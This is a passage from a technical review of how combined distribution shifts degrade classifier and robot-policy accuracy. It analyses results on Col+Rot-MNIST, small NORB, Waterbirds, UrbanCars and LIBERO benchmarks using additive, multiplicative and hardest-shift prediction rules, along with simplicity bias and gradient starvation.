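ERM's 61.9% in Kaur and colleagues' rotation-only version looks much worse than it is, because a quarter of the test labels are wrong. Suppose that a network puts a share r of the digits on the correct side of the low/high divide, and that the wrong labels fall on easy and difficult digits alike. Its measured accuracy is then

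0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r

The first term counts correct answers with correct labels, and the second counts wrong answers that match wrong labels. An accuracy of 61.9% gives r ≈ 74%. The network therefore misclassifies about 26% of the digits at 90°, compared with 3.9% at 75° on the standard dataset. Its task is also easier in one respect, because confusing a 6 with a 9 is not an error when both are high digits.

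Several differences between the setups could account for the remaining gap. Kaur and colleagues use two training angles rather than five, and the test angle is 30° outside the training range rather than 15°. The wrong labels make training harder, and the small images and simple network limit what the model can learn. No experiment varies these one at a time. The 61.9% is a fair measure of how this setup performs at 90°, but it does not show how much an unfamiliar rotation usually reduces performance.

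### Small NORB

Small NORB consists of photographs of toys from five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, lorries and cars. The photographers varied the lighting and the azimuth, the horizontal angle of the camera around the toy. Kaur and colleagues made lighting correlate with the category in training and removed that correlation in the test set. Azimuth is unrelated to the category but takes new values in the test set. A new azimuth can expose a side of the toy that no training image shows, whereas rotating a digit only turns the same strokes.

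ERM scored 65.5% with the lighting shift, 78.6% with the azimuth shift and 64.0% with both. As on the digits, the combined shift gave the lowest score, but it was only 1.5 points below the score for lighting alone, a difference that could come from the choice of random seeds.

Chance accuracy for five classes is 20%, so even the combined score is more than three times as high as guessing. The main reason is that the correlation between lighting and category disappears in the test set but does not reverse, so reliance on lighting can't push accuracy below chance as long as decisions based on shape do better than guessing. With five classes, the mixture formula becomes

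accuracy = 0.2m + (1 − m) · s

where m is now the share of decisions that follow lighting and s is still the accuracy of those based on shape. For example, if s were 90%, a score of 65.5% would mean that 35% of decisions followed lighting.

The same calculation shows how much the digits result depends on the reversal. By the formula for Colored MNIST, ERM's 30.9% on colour alone corresponds to following colour for about 68% of decisions. If the test set had removed the colour correlation instead of reversing it, the same network would have scored about 58%, which is above chance, while relying on colour just as often.

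A reversal would probably not have brought small NORB below chance either, because a five-class model would have to rely on the shortcut much more for that to happen. Assuming s is 90% and lighting never agrees with the correct category, accuracy would fall below chance (20%) only if lighting determined more than 78% of decisions. If lighting determined 35% of them, accuracy would be 58.5%.

### A colour-and-rotation dataset without a reversal

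Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, built another dataset of coloured and rotated digits, with the same low/high task and 25% label noise. They first made a grid of candidate environments, with rotation angles in steps of 45°. Each angle has ten environments, in which the rate at which colour agrees with the label falls from 100% to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the test environment, the digits are upright and colour is independent of the label.

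As on small NORB, a classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would score at chance, here 50%. In the training data, averaged over all ten environments at one angle, colour agrees with the label only 55% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. An ERM model trained on all ten together would therefore have higher training accuracy if it followed shape. In Col+Rot-MNIST, it would have higher training accuracy if it followed colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the training images.

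The angle in the test set need not be new either. Other candidate environments also have upright digits, so a model may have trained on upright digits with different colour correlations. In that case, only the combination of angle and colour strength is new. A method that does well on this dataset may not have dealt with the difficulties of Col+Rot-MNIST, even though the two datasets sound alike.

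Nguyen and colleagues used their dataset to study how the number of training environments affects accuracy. They drew between 3 and 17 environments from the grid, kept the total number of training images fixed, and selected models using data from the training environments only. Accuracy rose at first as they added environments and then declined, though their own method, which divides the work among several specialised sub-networks, was more robust. They attribute the decline to methods that discard useful information by forcing one representation to be the same across all environments. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two attributes, because adding environments can bring in new angles and new colour strengths at the same time. The grid would allow a cleaner comparison that varied only one of them.

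### Waterbirds with weather effects

In the original Waterbirds training set, most landbirds appear on land backgrounds and most waterbirds on water. Kaur and colleagues added weather effects to the photographs as a second attribute, unrelated to the type of bird, and shifted the distribution of these effects between training and test. They measured worst-group accuracy. The worst group in this dataset is usually birds on the unusual background for their type.

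ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 66.0% on the original dataset to 37.0% on the version with weather, a much larger difference than on the digits or the toys. The 37.0% is below chance, but for worst-group accuracy that is not evidence of a reversed correlation, and average accuracy could still be much higher. Worst-group accuracy is also hard to compare with the average accuracies from the other two datasets.

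There are at least two explanations for the drop. Weather effects may hide the details of the bird and cause errors on every background. Or they may obscure the bird more than the background, so that the model relies more on the background and makes most of its additional errors where the background is misleading. Kaur and colleagues did not test a shift in weather alone, so they could not measure its separate effect. Accuracy for each group would also help decide between the two explanations. If weather made birds harder to recognise on every background, accuracy should fall for waterbirds on water as well as waterbirds on land. If the model relied more on the background, the gap in accuracy between these groups should widen.

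The original Waterbirds training set has no standard division into environments, so experimenters have to choose one for the methods that compare environments. These methods can only use differences that the division exposes, so it was sensible for Kaur and colleagues to test them with other divisions too. ERM's objective doesn't use environments, so the 29-point drop doesn't depend on how a method uses them.

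### Missing controls

To measure the effects of two shifts and their combination, an experiment needs four scores: one with no shift, one for each shift alone and one for both together. Kaur and colleagues' main results include three of these scores for the digits and the toys, and two for Waterbirds.

| Dataset (ERM) | No shift | Correlated attribute only | Independent attribute only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
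| Col+Rot-MNIST, average accuracy | missing | 30.9% (colour) | 61.9% (rotation) | 25.2% |
| Small NORB, average accuracy | missing | 65.5% (lighting) | 78.6% (azimuth) | 64.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | missing | 66.0% | missing | 37.0% |

Without the first column, the scores show which test set was hardest but not how much accuracy each shift removed. On small NORB, 78.6% with new azimuths would be a small loss if the same model reached 82% on familiar ones and a large loss if it reached 98%. For the digits, the best possible accuracy can be calculated from how the dataset was built, and it serves as a rough substitute for the missing scores. On new images from the two training environments, the best possible rule scores 85% when colour is available and 75% when it is not. If the trained networks did no better than that rule, ERM lost at most about 54 points from the colour shift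 and 13 points from the rotation shift. Small NORB and Waterbirds have no such calculated ceiling, so their losses cannot be bounded in this way.

The conditions on the digits are also hard to compare because each has its own training set. The colour-only model trains on upright digits, while the combined model trains on digits at 15° and 60°. Adding rotation therefore changes both the training data and the test data. Part of the difference between 30.9% and 25.2% may come from training on two angles rather than from testing on a third. The rotation-only images are also greyscale, so that model has no colour channel to learn from.

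A cleaner experiment would train one model on the combined training set and test it on four sets. The first would keep the training angles and colours, the second would reverse only the colours, the third would change only the angle to 90°, and the fourth would do both. Because the model would be the same in every comparison, any difference in accuracy would have to come from the test images. This would need no new photographs or labels, because the experimenters generate the colours and rotations.

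## How separate losses combine

To judge whether two shifts make each other worse, an experimenter must predict what the model's accuracy would be if they did not. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy without any shift, A₁ and A₂ its accuracy under each shift alone, and A₁₂ its accuracy under both. Three simple rules give reasonable predictions of A₁₂ from the single-shift scores, and which is closest depends on how the model uses the attributes.

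### Three reference rules

| Rule | Predicted A₁₂ | Assumption | ERM on Col+Rot-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A₁ + A₂ − A₀ | Each shift removes a fixed number of percentage points | 17.8% |
| Multiplicative | A₁ · A₂ / A₀ | Each shift leaves a fixed fraction of the correct answers correct | 25.5% |
| Hardest shift dominates | min(A₁, A₂) | The milder shift adds nothing to the harder one | 30.9% |

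The last column uses Kaur and colleagues' ERM scores for colour alone (30.9%) and rotation alone (61.9%), with the 75% ceiling for shape as A₀. The observed score under both shifts is 25.2%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the multiplicative rule gives the closest prediction.

Nobody measured A₀ for these networks, so the predictions depend on the value assumed. The ceiling is 85% if colour is available and still reliable, and using that as A₀ would lower the multiplicative prediction to 22.5% and the additive one to 7.8%. Using the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues' greyscale network scored would raise them to 26.2% and 19.8%. The additive prediction is too low in each case, and the observed score lies within the range of the multiplicative predictions.

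If neither shift raises accuracy, the additive prediction is never above the multiplicative one, which is never above the hardest-shift one. The lowest and highest predictions differ by exactly the loss from the milder shift, here 75 − 61.9 = 13.1 points. If the milder shift lowers accuracy by only two points, all three predictions lie within two points of each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about which rule is right.

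Whether two shifts appear to interact depends on the rule used to predict their combined loss, so a claim that shifts "compound" means little unless it states the rule. ERM lost 44.1 points to colour, 13.1 to rotation and 49.8 to both. The combined loss is 7.4 points smaller than the sum, so the losses overlap under the additive rule. Under the multiplicative rule there is almost no interaction, and under the hardest-shift rule, rotation added to the loss from colour.

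With A₀ at 75%, the multiplicative rule predicts scores within about two points of those observed for 10 of Kaur and colleagues' 15 baselines. For the other five (IB-ERM, IB-IRM, DANN, C-MMD and CDANN), its predictions are 7 to 18 points too low. The additive rule's predictions are too low for all 15. This suggests that ERM's result is not specific to that training method, although the methods share a network and a dataset.

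### Why rotation makes reliance on colour more costly

The mixture formula, accuracy = m · p + (1 − m) · s, gives one explanation of why the multiplicative rule works here. As before, m is the share of decisions that follow colour, and p and s are the accuracies of colour-based and shape-based decisions. With the digits upright, s is at most 0.75. Rotating them to 90° lowers it to about 0.62, based on the rotation-only score. Colour is still right 10% of the time, so accuracy changes from 0.75 − 0.65m to 0.619 − 0.519m, and the share of colour-based decisions needed to bring accuracy below 50% falls from 38% to 23%.

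Two shifts can therefore bring a model below chance when neither would do so alone. For example, a network that follows colour for 30% of its decisions would score 55.5% with the colours reversed, 61.9% with a new angle and no colour cue, and 46.3% with both. The new angle removes some of the correct shape-based answers that had kept the average above 50%, but it does not make colour more misleading.

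The formula can also predict the combined scores. The colour-only score gives m, the rotation-only score replaces s, and no combined score enters the calculation:

| Method | m from the colour task | Predicted combined score | Observed combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 38% | 41.5% | 39.6% |
| Mixup | 77% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| IB-ERM | 73% | 24.3% | 41.2% |

This is illustrative arithmetic, and it rests on several assumptions:

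- The network relies on colour to the same degree in the colour-only and combined experiments, although it trained on different images in each.
- It reads colour equally well at any angle.
- Its shape-based decisions are right 75% of the time on upright digits, and as often as in the rotation-only experiment on digits at 90°.
- Whether it follows colour on an image does not depend on how difficult the shape is.

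The close result for IRM is weaker evidence than it looks. On colour alone, its network may have made the same prediction for every image, which would make its m of 38% meaningless. IRM's combined score also has a standard error of 6.7 points.

For the ten methods that fit the multiplicative rule, the mixture formula is always slightly too high, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. One possible reason is that networks rely on colour a little more when the digits are at unusual angles. For ERM, increasing m from 68% to 71% would remove the error, but the other assumptions could be wrong by that much too.

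The formula clearly fails for IB-ERM. To score 41.2%, IB-ERM would have to rely on colour for only 40% of its predictions in the combined task, compared with 73% in the colour-only task. Either training on two angles greatly reduced its reliance on colour, or the new angle made many of its colour-based predictions more random. Either way, the shifts interact in a way that a fixed m cannot represent.

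A little algebra connects the formula to the rules. Write s′ for the accuracy of shape-based decisions after rotation. If A₀ is s and A₂ is s′, then

- mixture − additive = m · (s − s′)
- mixture − multiplicative = m · p · (1 − s′/s)

The first difference is the overlap between the losses. Rotation can only cause errors on images where the network uses shape, so a network that relies heavily on colour loses less accuracy to rotation. For ERM the overlap is 0.68 × 13.1, or about 9 points. The second difference is only about 1 point, because p is 0.10. If colour were always wrong in the test set, p would be zero and the mixture formula would give exactly the multiplicative rule. How well that rule fits therefore depends partly on how strongly the test set reverses the correlation.

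### Small NORB and shared losses

On small NORB, where the lighting correlation disappears but does not reverse, the losses seem to overlap more. ERM scored 65.5% with the lighting shift, 78.6% with the azimuth shift and 64.0% with both. The hardest-shift rule predicts 65.5% for the combined shift, which is close. The other two rules both match the observed score if A₀ is about 80%.

The true A₀ may well be higher. Lighting correlates with category at 0.90 and 0.95 in the two training environments, so a network could do well on familiar images using lighting alone. If A₀ were 90%, the multiplicative rule would predict 57.2% and the additive rule 54.1%, both well below the observed 64.0%.

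Kaur and colleagues note that the small NORB environments contain different sets of toys. If toys that were new to the network caused some of its errors, that loss is present in all three shifted scores. A rule that starts from accuracy on familiar toys then counts the loss twice, once for lighting and once for azimuth, and its prediction is too low. The right A₀ would be accuracy on new toys with the original lighting and azimuths, which could be close to 80%. So the overlap on small NORB might be a real interaction between lighting and azimuth, or it might come from the change of toys. The digits do not have this problem, because each environment draws its digits from the same distribution.

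### Losses that exceed their sum

The mixture formula with a fixed m cannot give a combined loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. But a model that combines several cues on each image can lose much more than that sum, because the cues that remain reliable can correct one misleading cue but not two.

Suppose a task has two equally frequent classes and three cues that are independent given the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and two spurious attributes, colour and background, each agree with it 70% of the time in training. The log-odds are 1.10 for shape and 0.85 for each attribute, so shape outweighs either attribute alone but not both together (1.69). The most accurate rule on the training distribution is therefore a majority vote of the three cues.

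In the test sets, one or both attributes agree with the label only 10% of the time:

| Test set | Accuracy of the majority vote | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80.5% | none |
| One attribute reversed | 56.5% | 24 points |
| Both attributes reversed | 14.5% | 66 points |

The accuracy losses from reversing each attribute alone add up to 48 points, but reversing both together lowers accuracy by 66 points. The additive rule would predict an accuracy of 32.5%, the multiplicative rule 39.7% and the hardest-shift rule 56.5%, all far too high. Accuracy stays above chance when either attribute is reversed alone but falls far below it when both are.

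The cause is clearest in images where shape indicates the correct class but both attributes indicate the wrong one, because the attributes then outvote shape. These images make up 6.75% of the training set, 20.25% of the test set with one attribute reversed, and 60.75% of the test set with both reversed.

If c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the attributes agree with the label, the accuracy of the vote is

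0.75 · (c₁ + c₂) − 0.5 · c₁ · c₂

The first term is additive, and the product in the second term creates the interaction. If the two rates fall by d₁ and d₂, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 0.5 · d₁ · d₂. When both rates fall from 0.70 to 0.10, the excess is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points. If the test set only removed the correlations, both rates would fall to 0.50 and the excess would be 2 points. Shifting either attribute alone would then lower accuracy by 8 points, and shifting both would lower it by 18, to 62.5%. An interaction that is large when the correlations reverse can therefore be hard to detect when they only disappear.

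The opposite happens if colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training instead of 70%. Its log-odds are then 2.20, more than the 1.95 of shape and background together, so the best training rule always follows colour. Reversing the background therefore doesn't change accuracy. Reversing colour lowers accuracy to 10%, whether or not the background also reverses, so the hardest-shift rule is exactly right.

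These calculations assume ideal classifiers that know the training probabilities, and a trained network may weight the cues differently. They also apply to a same-kind combined shift, in which both attributes predict the label during training. In Col+Rot-MNIST, rotation does not predict the label, so it does not add a second misleading cue.

### A comparison of shift types at scale

Col+Rot-MNIST and small NORB are datasets with one pair of attributes each. Jeon and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 26 algorithms, 168 pairs of training and test sets and more than 100,000 models. The test covered the three elementary shifts of Wiles and colleagues (spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift) and every combination of them.

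For 165 of the pairs they built the shifts themselves from five datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Attributes that shift | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape (3 classes) | Object colour, background colour, size | 33.3% |
| Shapes3D | Shape (4 classes) | Object colour, background colour, size | 25% |
| Small NORB | Toy category (5 classes) | Azimuth, lighting, elevation | 20% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | Gender (2 classes) | Hair colour, smiling, hair style | 50% |
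| DeepFashion (photographs of clothes) | Type of clothing (2 classes) | Pattern, sleeve, fabric | 50% |

Each dataset has three attributes, so a single elementary shift can be applied in three ways, one for each attribute. Two different shifts can be assigned to two of the attributes in six ways, and three shifts can be assigned to all three attributes in six ways. The three single shifts and four combinations therefore give 3 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 33 training sets per dataset, and 165 in total. The other three pairs are real-world datasets: FMoW, iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals). In these, several shifts occur together and none can be removed separately, so they can't be used to measure how separate losses combine.

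In the training sets with a spurious correlation, 1% of the images are counterexamples, in which the attribute does not match the label in the usual way. In the test sets, all attribute values are equally common and independent of the label. Jeon and colleagues tuned each algorithm on held-out data with the same distribution as the training set, and repeated the experiments on the five controlled datasets with three random seeds.

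Most algorithms did worse under combined shifts than under single ones, and accuracy tended to fall further as the number of shifts increased. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen data shift and then low-data drift, and it was harder than the other two combined. But when the training data contained a spurious correlation, adding either of the other shifts to another attribute caused almost no further loss. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a particularly hard shift tends to dominate easier ones. This matches the hardest-shift rule, at least for combinations that include a spurious correlation.

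The two findings are more closely related than they appear. Only one of the three single shifts is a spurious correlation, but two of the three pairs contain one, and so does the triple. Average accuracy would therefore fall as shifts were added even if accuracy on each combination always equalled accuracy on its hardest shift. With made-up accuracies of 50% for spurious correlation, 70% for unseen data shift and 80% for low-data drift, the average would be 66.7% for single shifts, 56.7% for pairs and 50% for all three. The hardest shift doesn't always determine accuracy, because Jeon and colleagues also found that low-data drift and unseen data shift were harder in combination than alone. Still, a falling average is poor evidence that each additional shift lowers accuracy further.

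The amount of training data limits the comparison too. Some combinations of attribute values are rare, so the Shapes3D training sets range from 49 images (spurious correlation with unseen data shift) to 624 (low-data drift). Comparing shifts across these sets would partly measure the effect of training-set size. Jeon and colleagues therefore based their comparison mainly on dSprites, with 1,080 to 1,091 training images, and CelebA, with 224 to 227. This gives the result about spurious correlation a narrower basis than a reader might assume from the 168 pairs. They also repeated the experiments with two and three times as much data on Shapes3D, and with half and one and a half times as much on CelebA. The overall trends were similar, with some differences.

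### Why a second shift may seem to cost nothing

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy in this benchmark has a floor near chance. This is an inference from the design, which Jeon and colleagues did not test. A classifier that relied only on the spurious attribute would be right on about 99% of the training images. In the test set the attribute is unrelated to the label, so the same classifier would score 33.3% on dSprites and 50% on CelebA. If a model's accuracy is already close to that level, a second shift would not lower it much further, because unseen colours or rare hair styles make the core feature harder to recognise but do not systematically point to the wrong class.

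The multiplicative rule ignores this floor, but a small change takes it into account. If each shift turns some informed decisions into guesses, and does so independently of the other, then the part of the accuracy above chance is what gets multiplied:

A₁₂ = c + (A₁ − c) · (A₂ − c) / (A₀ − c)

where c is chance accuracy. Take a two-class task with A₀ = 95%, A₁ = 55% under a spurious correlation and A₂ = 70% under an unseen data shift. The ordinary multiplicative rule predicts 40.5%, which is lower than guessing. The corrected rule predicts 52.2%. The second shift costs 25 points alone but less than 3 points on top of the first, although by assumption the two shifts do not interact at all. On a graph of average accuracies, this would look very much like the hardest shift dominating.

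Whether the floor explains the actual result depends on how close the models were to chance. Jeon and colleagues report an average of 62.4% for their baseline network, a ResNet18 trained from scratch, but this average covers all five datasets and every type of shift, so it does not settle the question.

The scarcity of counterexamples could have a similar effect. At a 1% share, the dSprites training sets contain about 11 counterexamples and the CelebA sets about two. The network has to learn from these few images that the attribute is unreliable, and shifting another attribute does not change how many there are. This explanation does not require accuracy to be near chance. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by raising the share of counterexamples until accuracy under the spurious correlation is well above chance, and then adding the second shift.

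Under either explanation, the second shift could still do harm elsewhere. On Col+Rot-MNIST, where the correlation reverses and the accuracy floor for a classifier that uses only colour is 10% rather than 50%, ERM lost another 5.7 points when rotation changed as well. Jeon and colleagues also left out pairs of spurious correlations, where the majority vote lost more than the sum of the separate losses.

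### Direct measurements of interactions

Several groups outside image classification have compared the combined loss from several shifts with the loss predicted by a stated rule. Most of this work is on robot control, where the score is the share of tasks the robot completes. Because the robot isn't choosing among labels, this score has no chance level like a classifier's, and the results may not carry over to classifiers. They do show that overlap, rough independence and a combined loss greater than the sum of the separate losses are all plausible in practice.

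The strongest support for the hardest-shift rule comes from Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations, then changed seven factors, such as lighting, table texture and camera position, one or two at a time. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone. For two pairs, both involving new distractor objects, the robots succeeded more often than with the harder factor alone.

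A 6% margin does not rule out the multiplicative rule, however. Under that rule, adding the milder factor to the harder one reduces performance by the same percentage as the milder factor does alone. If that percentage is less than 6%, a pair that follows the rule also falls within the margin.

Xie and colleagues also tested pairs on a real robot, which completed 91.7% of its tasks without a shift:

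| Change | Observed | Additive | Multiplicative | Hardest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 52.8% | | | |
| New distractors | 80.6% | | | |
| New background | 88.9% | | | |
| Texture and distractors | 50.0% | 41.7% | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Texture and background | 55.6% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 52.8% |

The observed scores are closest to the hardest-shift rule's predictions, but there are too few trials to distinguish between the rules. Three new textures, six tasks and two trials per task give 36 trials, so 52.8%, 50.0% and 55.6% correspond to 19, 18 and 20 successes. The standard error of each score is about 8 points.

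A larger experiment found more damage than the multiplicative rule predicts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They changed six factors in simulation, singly and in pairs, and ran 2,000 trials for each condition. Their measure of interaction is a covariance among successful trials. In the notation used above, with S for the sum of the four success rates, it simplifies to

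gap = (A₀ · A₁₂ − A₁ · A₂) / S²

The gap is therefore negative exactly when A₁₂ is below the multiplicative prediction, A₁ · A₂ / A₀. Fei and colleagues found the gap consistently negative across the pairs.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its sign because of the division by S². In the paper's main table, OpenVLA-OFT has success rates of 97.1% without changes, 59.7% with a new camera viewpoint and 37.2% with a new starting position for the robot. The multiplicative rule predicts 22.9% for both changes, and the additive rule gives an impossible −0.2%. If the true joint rate were 18%, almost 5 points below the multiplicative prediction, the gap would be only about −0.01.

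Fei and colleagues attribute the negative gaps to entangled representations, in which a change in one factor disturbs how the model processes another. They call generalisation "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and success rates alone can't identify the cause. Their result may differ from Xie and colleagues' partly because of training. Xie and colleagues' simulated robots learned from demonstrations in many different environments. Fei and colleagues write that models trained with fixed camera angles or consistent lighting often fail when the viewpoint or the robot's starting position changes slightly. A model that has seen each factor vary might cope better when two change at once, but neither experiment tests this.

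*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark for robot-control models, contains the clearest cases of combined losses that exceed the sum of the separate ones. It compares each combination of changes with its hardest component. For some combinations, success fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although the individual changes left it between 69.6% and 99.2%. Two of these combinations are pairs. When each change alone leaves success at 69.6% or more, the additive rule predicts at least 39.2% for a pair and the multiplicative rule at least 48.4%, both far above the observed rates. According to the paper, a score below the hardest component does not prove an interaction, since independent failures can accumulate, but the drops for these two pairs are too large for that explanation.

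Interactions within one system can also differ in direction. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, a 2026 study of vision-based driving, groups its results by pairs and triples of factors to separate combinations that amplify a loss from those that reduce it. *Beyond Invariance* (2026) compares the joint effects of six factors with the additive rule, using a model that takes several types of input. Of the 15 possible pairs of factors, eight (53.3%) had a positive interaction and seven (46.7%) a negative one. Ignoring sign, the interactions averaged 0.084. Random error would also produce a nearly even split and an average size above zero, so it would take repeated runs to show which pairs really interact.

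## Which shortcut a model uses, and why removing one can strengthen another

How much performance a model loses when several attributes shift at once depends on how heavily it relies on each. When several attributes predict the label in training, a network rarely relies on them equally. Its reliance on an attribute depends on how well the attribute predicts the label, how easily the network can learn it, and how early in training it becomes useful. The attributes also compete, so a method that makes a network ignore one can make it more vulnerable to shifts in another.

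### Predictive strength and ease of learning

An ideal classifier weights each cue only by its predictive strength. The weight is the cue's log-odds, as in Colored MNIST (2.94 for a cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time). Trained networks can weight cues very differently because some patterns are easier to learn than others.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple patterns before, or instead of, complicated ones. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the usual theoretical model of this bias, which Shah and colleagues, among others, had used in 2020. In this model, the core feature and the spurious attribute both predict the label perfectly, but the spurious attribute is simpler, for example because a straight line separates its values.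 Ink colour is simpler than digit shape in this sense, because a weighted sum of pixel values can tell red from green, while digit shapes need a more complicated boundary. A network can reach 100% training accuracy using either colour or shape, so nothing in the data favours shape.

A model can also rely more on a cue that is easier to learn than on one that predicts the label better. In the linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the spurious attribute has the value +B or −B and indicates the correct label with probability p. The first steps of training change its weight in proportion to (2p − 1) · B, so its contribution to the output, which is the weight times B, is proportional to (2p − 1) · B². A cue with p = 0.95 and B = 1 then contributes 0.9 units, while a cue with p = 0.70 and B = 2 contributes 1.6. The weaker predictor contributes more at this stage because its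 value varies more from image to image.

### Gradient starvation

An early lead can slow down the learning of everything else. Write m for the margin, the classifier's output counted as positive when it favours the correct label. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and an image's pull on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.047 at a margin of 3. Once the network classifies an image confidently from its background, that image contributes less than a tenth as much to learning any other cue, including the object's shape, as it did at a margin of 0. Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

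The images that contradict the background keep their influence on training. Suppose the background is right for 95% of the images and gives a margin of 3 on those and −3 on the rest. The factor for the misleading 5% is 0.95, so together they affect training about as much as the other 95%. What the network learns next depends on which other cues are right in those images. If a second shortcut is right in most of them, the network can learn that shortcut instead of the core feature.

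### Reliance on a shortcut in easy tasks

Simplicity bias does not explain every shortcut. In the easy tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues study, the core feature is as simple as the spurious attribute and predicts the label better, so the failure must come from the geometric and statistical skews mentioned earlier.

Geometric skew affects the classifier with the widest margin, which is the one that gives every training image a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights it needs grow with the number of images, and they suspect that larger datasets contain more difficult examples. Using the spurious attribute for the majority of images, where it is right, leaves the core feature to separate only the small minority where it is wrong. That takes smaller weights overall. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority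 alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With B = 1, the weight w on the spurious attribute satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the attribute in an image lowers its margin by 2w, so an image with a margin of 1 is misclassified if w exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees that w exceeds 0.5 when r is below 1/16. When r is close to 1, the upper bound allows almost no reliance on the attribute.

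Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. The first steps give the spurious attribute weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps would remove this weight, but the loss is small by then, so the corrections are small too. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without geometric skew, the attribute's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand units to a million.

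They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one in which the spurious attribute matched the label and one in which it indicated the wrong label, then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new examples, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the attribute, on digits and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

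### How early a cue becomes reliable

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliably a texture predicts the label. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the texture matched the object's class with probability p. In their conflict test, the texture always belonged to a different class from the object.

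One set of experiments used seven fixed image representations, most from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The information column below uses the paper's formula for the number of bits the texture gives about the class, log₂ 10 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p) / 9).

| Texture matches class in training | Information (calculated) | Conflict test: object's class chosen | Conflict test: texture's class chosen |
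|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 85.5% |

With uninformative textures, the classifiers chose the texture's class about as often as they would if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes (43.1% / 9 = 4.8%). Accuracy fell by 12 points as the match rate rose to 75%, and by another 33.5 points between 75% and 100%. At 100%, the training data contain no counterexamples, so using the texture never leads to a wrong answer in training. Degrading the images did not help. When the texture always matched the class, classifiers trained on degraded images had a conflict accuracy of only 5.6%.

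The fixed representations show the effect of reliability but not of timing. To test timing, Park and colleagues trained whole networks in two stages, first with textures at a chosen match rate and then with highly predictive textures. After the first stage, conflict accuracy was 30.5% for networks trained on uninformative textures and 8.8% for those trained on a 75% match. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) of the second stage, these fell to 4.7% and 0.2%, and after 48 epochs both were zero.

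The early advantage lasted longer on simpler images. In a task with four artificial shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network reached 81.2% conflict accuracy if it saw random textures first, compared with 5.6% under ordinary training. On textured digits, after one epoch of second-stage training, a network scored 63.3% if the early match rate had been 25%, but 12.5% if it had been 75%. Early exposure can therefore delay reliance on a shortcut, though it gave no lasting protection on the photographs. All these experiments have a single shortcut, so they do not show which of two a network would rely on.

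### UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two equally predictive shortcuts, the background and a second object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickups and vans. They cut each car out of a photograph, pasted it onto an urban background (e.g. an alley) or a country one (e.g. a forest road), and placed the second object to its right. Urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

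The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. They are independent of each other once the type of car is known. Each class has 4,000 training images. In the validation and test sets, both attributes are unrelated to the label.

Li and colleagues call an attribute "common" if it matches the car and "uncommon" if it does not. They first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. Three gaps then measure how far accuracy falls below that figure:

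- The background gap uses images where only the background is uncommon.
- The object gap uses images where only the object is uncommon.
- The combined gap uses images where both are uncommon.

They prefer these to worst-group accuracy, which reflects only the images where both attributes mislead and does not separate the two shortcuts. The gaps for ERM, with a ResNet-50 network, were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points, from an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. In terms of accuracy:

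| Background | Object | Share of training images | Number (calculated) | ERM accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90.25% | 7,220 | 99.2% |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 380 | 82.3% |
| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 380 | 86.4% |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 20 | 28.4% |

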